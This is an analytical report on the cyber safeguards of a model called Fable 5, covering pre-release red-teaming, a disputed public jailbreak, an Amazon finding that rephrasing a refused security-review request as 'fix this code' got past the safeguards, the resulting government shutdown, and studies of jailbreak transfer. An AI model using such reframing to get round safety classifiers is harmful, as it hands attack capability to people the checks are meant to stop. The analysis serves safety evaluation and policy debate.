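There is a reasonable case for allowing some security work, such as finding vulnerabilities. Most of the security profession holds that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government has taken the same view. If many models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly hurts the people who would repair it. Anthropic still blocks automatic exploit writing because attackers can build exploits from public reports and patches.

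Applying the rule is much harder. In the open-source test in the capabilities table, Anthropic gave each model about 830 starting points in 228 software projects, with no clues about what was wrong. Mythos 5 caused a crash from about 664 and Opus 4.8 from about 510. So only Mythos 5 succeeded on at least 150 starting points, and both models succeeded on up to 510. A classifier reading the requests would have had almost nothing to tell the two groups apart.

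The classifier can judge somewhat better after reading the answer, because by then the model may have described the flaw. But it would still have to estimate whether a rival model could have found the flaw, which is hard because a flaw that took a long chain of reasoning to find can look simple once someone has pointed it out. The category of benign uses has the same problem. It includes fixing "simple or already identified" vulnerabilities, but a user who asks for a repair without naming the flaw is also asking the model to look for one, and that flaw may not be simple. The request in the Amazon report was of this kind.

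Anthropic handled the uncertainty by giving Fable 5's safeguards a wide safety margin. It changed this approach with Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, which allows vulnerability discovery in source code, according to its system card. The newer model's safeguards still aim to block the same risky dual-use exchanges.

### Who tested the safeguards before release

Most of the testing used a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic wrote for its testers, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Many testers attacked Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5.

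| Tester | System attacked | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty with the company GraySwan | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts | No universal bypass; two that worked on one task each |
| Private bounty with GraySwan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful bypass |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
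| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal bypass |
| 10a Labs | Classifiers, model not stated | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
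| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public bypass techniques | No harmful single request answered |

The two successes in the public bounty were both on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. Each required the participant to reframe the particular question, build supporting software around the model, or both. Reframing could therefore get past these safeguards before launch, but nobody in the bounty found a version that carried over from one task to another.

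UK AISI got further in less time. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a bypass that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes completed several malicious steps but did not reliably finish a long task. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. It cautioned that its testing window was short and its methods needed a lot of adapting, so the time it took does not measure how strong the safeguards are.

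Fable 5 complied with none of the unnamed partner's harmful single requests, whereas UK AISI had quick success on single questions. The results may differ because the partner used techniques that were already public, which Anthropic could have trained against, while UK AISI developed its own. UK AISI's quick success would also fit Anthropic's decision to weight the training data towards long tasks, although neither organisation gives that as the reason.

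The most worrying result comes from Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, because writing Firefox exploits is where the stronger model is furthest ahead of Opus 4.8. Its approach first worked on an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt to the launch version. According to the launch post, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful bypass on complex, realistic tasks "on our production system". This is compatible with the Trajectory Labs result only because Trajectory Labs was attacking the stand-in. The exploit therefore came from Opus 4.8, so the test shows that the safeguards could be bypassed but not what Fable 5 would have produced.

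The best comparison between models comes from Anthropic's automated red-teamer, a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse. It tries to get the target model to complete a short task by breaking the task into smaller pieces and going back to an earlier point whenever it is blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, so the 5% may include little of real use to an attacker. The drop is still strong evidence that the new safeguards resist this kind of step-by-step attack much better than the old ones, at least against an automated attacker of that strength.

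### What the published hours count

According to the launch post, "over 1,000 hours" of external bounty testing produced no universal bypass. That figure comes from the system card, where Anthropic estimated that the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty represented "on the order of 1,000 hours" of effort. All of those attempts were against the stand-in. By that estimate, they averaged 36 seconds each, which suggests that many were quick tries. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point after a block, but a real attacker could do both.

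Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published three days after the launch, gives a larger figure of "thousands of hours in total" for testing by the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. The two figures don't conflict, but Anthropic has not broken down the larger one. Apart from the bounty, the outside testing with published times adds up to a few weeks of work at most.

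The total is also less informative than the kind of attacker behind it. Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and that a universal bypass would probably appear eventually. In a footnote to the launch post, it defines a universal bypass as any prompt or program that lets someone use the model as if the safeguards weren't there. The launch safeguards roughly met these more modest expectations. Skilled testers made real progress within days, but none had a universal bypass when the model went on sale.

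### The bypass claimed in public

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who has a long record of getting around AI models' safeguards, announced on X that Fable 5's restrictions had been bypassed. As evidence, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said was the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

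An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that the posts did not show a bypass of the safety systems. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers working. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

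The distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound, and a leaked system prompt is not evidence against it, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The claim about which model wrote the answers is also plausible, because Opus 4.8 takes over within the same conversation, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional evaluators had trouble telling which of the two models they were testing. But the judgement that the answers were harmless is Anthropic's own, and an outside expert would need the full answers and a record of which model produced each one to confirm it. On the public evidence, Pliny got past some of the model's refusals, but nobody has shown that the cyber classifiers failed.

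Later commentary often left out these qualifications. In late June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", without mentioning Anthropic's reply. By then the US government had acted on a different report, from researchers at Amazon, which readers could easily confuse with Pliny's posts. Pliny had publicly posted answers on many subjects, and Anthropic disputed that Fable 5 had written all of them. The Amazon report, which reached the government privately, concerned software vulnerabilities that Anthropic agreed Fable 5 had found.

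## The Amazon report: asking for a fix instead of a security review

The US government restricted Fable 5 about a day after it heard of Amazon's findings, but the report still does not seem to be public. The most detailed account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic privately gave her a copy and asked for her opinion, and that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. She told a journalist, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. The other main account is from Anthropic, which had an incentive to present the finding as minor. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

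### What the researchers did

According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source software with known vulnerabilities from the public CVE list, along with new code that they had planted flaws in. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 complied. The researchers took several more steps, by hand, to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

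The researchers already knew where the flaws were, so they could easily check the answers. But this also meant the experiment left out the hardest part of an attacker's job, finding a flaw that nobody has reported. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026)) that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. Fable 5 may have seen descriptions of the public flaws during training, although that would not have helped with the planted ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the safeguards treated two requests about the same code differently, but much weaker evidence of how much an attacker could have learned.

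The accounts differ on the last step. Anthropic says that in one case the model itself produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris wrote that the researchers turned the model's output into test scripts, and she told the Washington Examiner that someone could then develop those scripts into "proof of concept code", meaning code that proves a flaw is real. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, used the same term in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) for the ability that had apparently alarmed the White House. All three may be describing the same output, but it is unclear how much of the work the model did. This matters because a person who can turn a patch into a demonstration of the flaw by hand already has some of the skill the safeguards are supposed to withhold.

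It is also unclear whether a classifier blocked the original request or the model refused it because of its training. Moussouris writes only that Fable 5 refused. A classifier block is more likely, because Anthropic's remedy was to retrain a classifier.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon found the technique within two days of Fable 5's release. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the company promptly told Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors.

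Other reports contradict parts of this. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised broad concerns about frontier models, not a specific problem with Anthropic's. A White House official told WIRED that the call was on Friday but was about Fable 5. It is also unclear whose idea the testing was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but nobody has made public what they said.

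The two sides also describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", which was not explained. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected.

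At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by NewsTimes as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

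US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening that the order meant the model could not remain available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. If that report is right, the worldwide shutdown was the purpose of the order, not a side effect of export law.

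Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the decision. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to correct the problem first.

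The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his department had assessed "diversion risks", and he had concluded appropriate safeguards were in place. The remaining controls ended on June 30, 18 days after they were imposed. Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

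### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI czar and now co-chaired a presidential advisory council, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a blog's collection of reactions, quotes the central passage. Sacks argued that Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's cyber capabilities can get them. He said Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability in the guardrails, "big or small", because it had promoted the idea that Mythos was dangerous enough to need regulation. He also said that a trusted partner had found a vulnerability, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model.

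Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the problem. He denied any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also rejected Anthropic's claim that the bypass was not serious, arguing that anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

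Sacks said he believed all this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand too. His strongest point is that a company that says its model is too dangerous to release without safeguards should expect officials to take any hole in those safeguards seriously. Officials with only a few hours are also unlikely to work out how large the hole is.

The claim that Amodei refused to fix the bypass is harder to assess. Anthropic developed the new classifier during the weeks of talks, so it could hardly have built it in the 90 minutes its source describes. The only practical option that afternoon was to withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that pausing access would have been enough to prevent the order, and that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". Even thezvi, who considers the alleged bypass nonsense, thinks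 Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case.

Officials also gave a reason that had little to do with Amazon's technique. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. An official also said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this reasoning, the problem was that a model this strong was publicly available, so showing that one bypass was minor would not have solved it.

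Concern about Mythos had been growing before Amazon's warning. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By that account, Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had approved. Semafor reported that suspicion of Chinese access had also played a part. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

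In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to for this kind of letter.

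Kessler's testimony bases the order on the model's risk and not on Amazon's report alone. If his department had a wider evaluation, critics who dismiss the report have answered only part of the government's case. The order came a day after the warning, so any evaluation of the technique would have had to be very quick, but a general assessment of the model could have started earlier. The department has not published one, so outsiders cannot tell what any such assessment covered or whether it included Fable 5's safeguards.

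The only public indication of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published this summary on the day the controls ended, and it does not show what CAISI advised before June 12. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original safeguards had collapsed.

### Anthropic's reply and the open letter

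In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow bypasses, so the government's standard, under which one such bypass justifies a recall, would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and a technical basis.

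At that stage, Anthropic called the technique only a "potential" bypass and was not certain that the report it had reviewed was the one behind the order. By June 30, it was calling the technique a bypass without qualification. It described the behaviour as a borderline case, a routine defensive task that the classifier had been blocking as part of its safety margin. Its final position was therefore that something harmless had got past the safeguards. Anthropic published this as it announced a settlement with the government, and may have had diplomatic reasons for accepting the word "bypass".

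"That is not a guardrail bypass," Moussouris writes of asking a model to fix bugs, explain why the fixes matter and write tests for them. She thinks the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that no developer can remove a model's ability to answer them without making it worse at repairing software. She compares the order with the 2013 changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement, whose rules on "intrusion software" were so broad that they accidentally covered vulnerability reporting. She later helped renegotiate those rules.

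Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and about 100 on Monday. On Tuesday, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150. The signatories included security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they accepted that models of Mythos's class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were uniquely good. They also said that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they questioned whether the reported behaviour counted as an offensive capability.

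Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report when they signed the letter. Their letter is good evidence of what security professionals need and already do with other models, but not of what Amazon found. Stamos told Axios that the finding had some limits. Nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, he said, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

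Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris, the reviewer Anthropic chose, as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed the dispute. Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the experiment correctly, and thezvi had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken. But her account is one reader's summary, and it leaves out important details, such as how many programs the researchers tried and how often Fable 5 complied.

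### How much a fix reveals

Kahn sets out the argument behind the government's concern. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so someone who asks for a fix learns something about where the vulnerability is. An attacker could ask in the same words as a maintainer.

For example, a program might copy a file name into a space that holds 64 characters without checking the name's length. A security reviewer would report that a longer name can overwrite other data in memory, while a programmer fixing the code would add a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the code before and after the fix can see where the flaw was and what kind of input triggers it, even if neither the request nor the answer mentions security.

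Tests reveal more about the flaw. To check the repair, the programmer writes a script that supplies an overlong name and confirms that the program rejects it. The same script may crash the old version, so a test for a patch can also demonstrate the flaw. This would explain why Moussouris described scripts that test patches while Anthropic described a demonstration of an exploit.

Attackers already study public patches to find the flaws they fix, but users can protect themselves by installing those patches. If someone gets a fix from an AI model and keeps it private, the flaw stays open on every other computer that runs the software, and the software's maintainers may not know the flaw exists. The flaws in Amazon's test did not pose this danger because they were either already public or in code the researchers had written themselves.

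A repair also reveals less than a good security review in some respects. A model that fixes a large file may change dozens of lines, most of them unrelated to security, and the user has to work out which ones matter. The changes alone don't show how serious a flaw is or whether an attacker could reach it in a running system. Turning a crash into a working attack also takes much more work, as Opus 4.8's uneven results in Anthropic's tests showed. thezvi argues that an attacker who has to do this remaining work gains little over what weaker models already offer.

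The argument therefore holds for where a flaw is and what kind of flaw it is, and often for the input that triggers it. But being able to get repairs from Fable 5 does not necessarily mean being able to get the attacks that made Mythos worrying.

### Whether it was a bypass

The simplest conclusion is that the safeguard failed. Sacks took this view, and *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, similarly described the finding as a way to elicit dual-use capabilities that Fable 5 was not supposed to provide. This conclusion holds only if Anthropic intended to withhold the information however the user asked for it. There is some evidence that it did. Fable 5 refused the direct request, and Anthropic later trained a classifier to block the indirect one. The classifiers check answers as well as requests, so they could have blocked the output even after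 letting the request through, but they did not.

To justify shutting down the model, however, the failure would also have to expose something more dangerous than Amazon found. thezvi presents, then rejects, the argument that the failure alone is enough: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the important fact is that the bear was out. The comparison works if a single barrier separates the public from everything Mythos can do. But Fable 5's classifiers assess each exchange, so a classifier that allows a repair may still block a request to write an exploit. Further tests would be needed to show whether the same wording led to anything worse, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

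thezvi proposes a way to find out. Researchers would choose real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos had exploited and weaker models could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the reworded request and others using weaker models. If the first group did no better, the bypass would have given them no useful advantage on that task. This would be a much stronger test than Amazon's because it would measure what an attacker gains, but it would need careful handling, since the flaw would still be open.

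Moussouris and thezvi conclude that the request was legitimate and nothing failed. Their conclusion holds only if Fable 5 was always meant to repair vulnerable code, even when the repair reveals a flaw the user had not identified. Anthropic's policy of allowing fixes for "simple or already identified" vulnerabilities only partly supports this. The vulnerabilities in the report seem to have been simple, but the researchers had not pointed them out to Fable 5.

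This conclusion also doesn't explain the first refusal. If the information was safe to give in a repair, there was little reason to withhold it in a review, so the refusal was either a mistake or, as Anthropic says, a deliberate block on a request that was probably harmless. If it was deliberate, asking for a fix got past a limit Anthropic had set, even if it did little harm. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". Her statement is compatible with her view that the request was legitimate, since people can test a safeguard with an ordinary request, but it makes it harder to say the safeguards worked as intended.

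A better explanation of both responses is that the classifier distinguished the requests by their wording, even though the answers would have contained much the same information. This assumes that the fix revealed roughly what the review would have, which is likely for small programs with known flaws but can't be confirmed without the outputs. It also assumes that the classifier reacted to how the researchers described the task. The wording is the obvious candidate because the code was the same both times, but the classifier may have reacted to the answers instead, since a list of vulnerabilities looks more suspicious than a corrected file.

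The wording of a request gives the classifier some evidence about who is asking, because people who ask for a fix are probably more likely to be maintainers than those who ask only for a list of vulnerabilities. But attackers can easily change their wording, so this evidence is worth very little once the technique is widely known. Treating the two kinds of request differently then mainly inconveniences honest users who describe their work in security terms.

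A developer can therefore remove the inconsistency by allowing security reviews or by blocking the equivalent requests for fixes. In *AI #173*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could either stop blocking security reviews or take away much of Fable 5's ability to write code. Moussouris likewise wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Both were too pessimistic about a classifier's ability to block the specific technique, but they were right that blocking it would affect ordinary programming, as Anthropic admitted when it introduced the new classifier. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead allowed users to ask for a search for vulnerabilities without describing it as a repair.

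## Could weaker models do the same? The comparison tests

Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by arguing that weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so an attacker would gain little by tricking Fable 5 into finding them. The company checked this during its talks with the government and published the results on June 30, 2026, the day the export controls ended.

### The models Anthropic compared

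Anthropic reports that "many less capable models" could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It names its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic names Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7.

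GPT-5.5's success is the least informative, because GPT-5.5 may not be much weaker at cybersecurity. In its June review of the public evidence on the Mythos models, the research group Epoch AI relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. Haiku 4.5 is better evidence, since it belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Kimi K2.7 matters most for judging what an attacker gains. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where no developer can add a classifier, read the requests or close the account.

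Anthropic has not published the prompts, the number of attempts, the success rates, or its rule for deciding that two results were the same. It reports only what each model "could" do, which may describe a single success by a model that usually fails. For example, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰). Without the prompts, readers also can't tell how much help the models had. A tester who tells a model which part of the code to examine has already done most of the search. A model that lists fifty suspicious lines will probably include the right one.

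If the models' training data included descriptions of the publicly listed flaws, a tie between Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 might mean only that both had learned those descriptions. Results for the flaws that Amazon's researchers planted would avoid this problem, but Anthropic has not reported them separately.

Exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it, so it is also odd that only "many" models could find the flaws while every model could write the demonstration. Anthropic may have told the models where the flaw was before asking for the demonstration, or the one flaw they were asked to demonstrate may have been especially easy to exploit.

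The open letter from security professionals offers less independent support than it seems to. According to CyberScoop, the signatories wrote that people could reproduce the findings with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. Moussouris, a signatory, had a copy of Amazon's report but acknowledges that her colleagues had not read it when they signed. They were probably relying on their general experience of what those models can do.

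Anthropic's claim is probably right despite these gaps. The flaws were simple by every published account, and in Anthropic's pre-release tests, Opus 4.8 reproduced known vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 did.

### Why this is not evidence of transfer

Anthropic's comparison is evidence that weaker models can produce the same outputs. It does not establish that the bypasses carry over to those models, because no bypass is needed when a model answers the direct request.

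In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass". At least some models must therefore have answered a direct request, but the company did not say which. When it published the longer list, it did not say how it had worded its requests to each model.

If Opus 4.8 was one of the models that answered directly, Fable 5's refusal did little or nothing for security in this case. A user of Anthropic's apps could have asked for a security review, accepted the switch to Opus 4.8 and received the same list of flaws. This would support Anthropic's view that the finding was harmless. However, the classifier could not have detected in advance that the flaws were easy to find.

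Amazon's researchers may already know the answer, because they also asked Opus for a security review. The published accounts include Fable 5's refusal but not Opus's response. If Opus reviewed the code without objection, there was no refusal for the rewording to bypass on that model.

### A test that would separate the two

To measure transfer and replication separately, a researcher would test the strong model with its safeguards and at least one weaker model. Each model would get two requests about the same code, a direct one for a security review and a reframed one for a repair. For each attempt, the researcher would record both whether the system answered and whether the answer was correct.

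The invented results below show why both scores are necessary. The last column is the share of reframed requests each model answered, multiplied by the share of those answers that were correct.

| Model | Answers direct request | Answers reframed request | Answers that are correct | Correct results from reframed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 5% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Weak model A | 98% | 98% | 93% | 91% |
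| Weak model B | 5% | 95% | 15% | 14% |
| Weak model C | 5% | 95% | 93% | 88% |

Model A replicates the output, but the bypass does not transfer to it because the model answers the direct request anyway. The bypass transfers to model B, but that model's answers are mostly wrong. The bypass also transfers to model C, which replicates the output.

Someone who tried only the reframed request and reported only the final column would see almost no difference between A and C. But C's developer has a weakness to fix, while A's developer either chose to allow such requests or never tried to block them. Anthropic's published results do not show whether Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 each resemble A or C.

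When testing Fable 5, the researcher would also have to log which model wrote each answer, because a reply from Opus 4.8 after a block could otherwise count as a success for Fable 5. Including Mythos 5 would also be useful because it lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. If Fable 5 gave worse answers to the reframed request than Mythos 5 gave to the direct one, the difference would show how much answer quality an attacker loses by having to ask indirectly.

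### Published measurements of transfer

Nobody has published such a test of Fable 5 and its competitors, but researchers have measured the transfer of bypasses between other models. Most of these studies test refusals trained into the model rather than separate classifiers, and their prompts are much more contrived than a request to fix some code.

Even models with the same training can have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models on about 3,200 bypass prompts. The researchers used 25 collections of training text and three models trained on each, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. They then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order.

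For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the two agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

- Same initial training run, safety training repeated: 0.984
- Separate runs on the same text: 0.811
- Separate runs on different text: 0.779

Of 91 bypass templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on its partner in 67% of pairs from the same training run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. Still, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate run on the same text. A prompt that does well on one model will usually do fairly well on a similar one, but a tester cannot assume that both have the same worst weakness.

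This is relevant to how Anthropic tested Fable 5 before release, because many testers instead attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards. A separate classifier should keep its weaknesses when a developer moves it to another model, but a probe may not, because the developer has to retrain it on each model's activations. Chang and colleagues studied models with at most a billion parameters and no classifiers, so their results are a reason to test the finished system but don't prove that testing on Opus 4.8 was misleading.

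Similarity between models also helps to predict transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 prompts, with ten answers to each. They scored each answer for harmfulness and helpfulness. They defined a bypass's strength on a model as the average of the ten scores, and its success as the highest. Stronger bypasses were more likely to work on other models, especially those that represented ordinary text in a similar way internally. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. When the researchers made two models more alike, transfer between them increased, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

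The difference between strength and success also matters for Anthropic's comparison. Saying that a model "could" produce a result is close to reporting its best score from ten attempts, which doesn't show how reliable the model is.

Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, so their results do not show whether bypasses pass more easily from strong models to weak ones or from weak to strong. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines transfer from large models to small ones and whether developers could use it for defence. In one example, a prompt written to defeat a model with 70 billion parameters also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m, which has 125 million. But Meta released OPT-125m in 2022 without training it to refuse, so it is unclear what the prompt bypassed. The paper counts a prompt as transferring if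 it causes harmful behaviour in the new model, even if that model would have answered the plain request.

Stronger models seem harder to defeat, at least for automated attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to talk other language models into harmful answers, in more than 600 pairings. Success depended largely on the difference in general ability between the two, as measured by a broad knowledge test, and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their ability would predict, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. They also cite earlier work in which capable models refused more consistently, while weak ones often failed to produce anything harmful because they lacked the ability. A low success rate on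 a weak model can therefore mean strong safeguards or poor ability, which is another reason to score refusals and correctness separately.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on cybersecurity. It reports Anthropic's own tests of an open-weight model from a competitor, the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple bypass techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Success against a lightly protected model may therefore be weak evidence that a bypass would work on a well-protected one.

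None of these studies covers the change of task that Amazon's researchers used. That change required no clever attacker and no unusual text, so a more capable target model would not obviously be better at resisting it. Whether such a request carries over to other models probably depends mostly on where each developer draws the line between repairing code and reviewing it.

### Easy flaws and hard flaws

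Bypassing a strong model's safeguards can help an attacker very little with one piece of code and a great deal with another. In an invented example, a strong and a weak model both answer every request. On easy flaws, the strong model succeeds 95% of the time and the weak one 93%, so the strong model adds 2 percentage points. On hard flaws, the figures are 60% and 10%, so it adds 50 points. A researcher who tested only easy flaws would badly underestimate how much an attacker gains from the strong model on hard ones.

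The gain also depends on how often the bypass works. Someone who fails to get an answer from the strong model can still turn to the weak one. If the strong model answers a share q of the reframed requests, and s and w are the success rates of the strong and weak models, then the attacker succeeds with probability q × s + (1 − q) × w. Subtracting the w that the weak model offers on its own leaves

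capability gain = q × (s − w)

On the hard flaws in the example, the formula gives 50 points if every reframed request gets through, 10 if one in five does, and 0 if the classifier catches them all. It assumes the requests that get through are no easier or harder than the rest.

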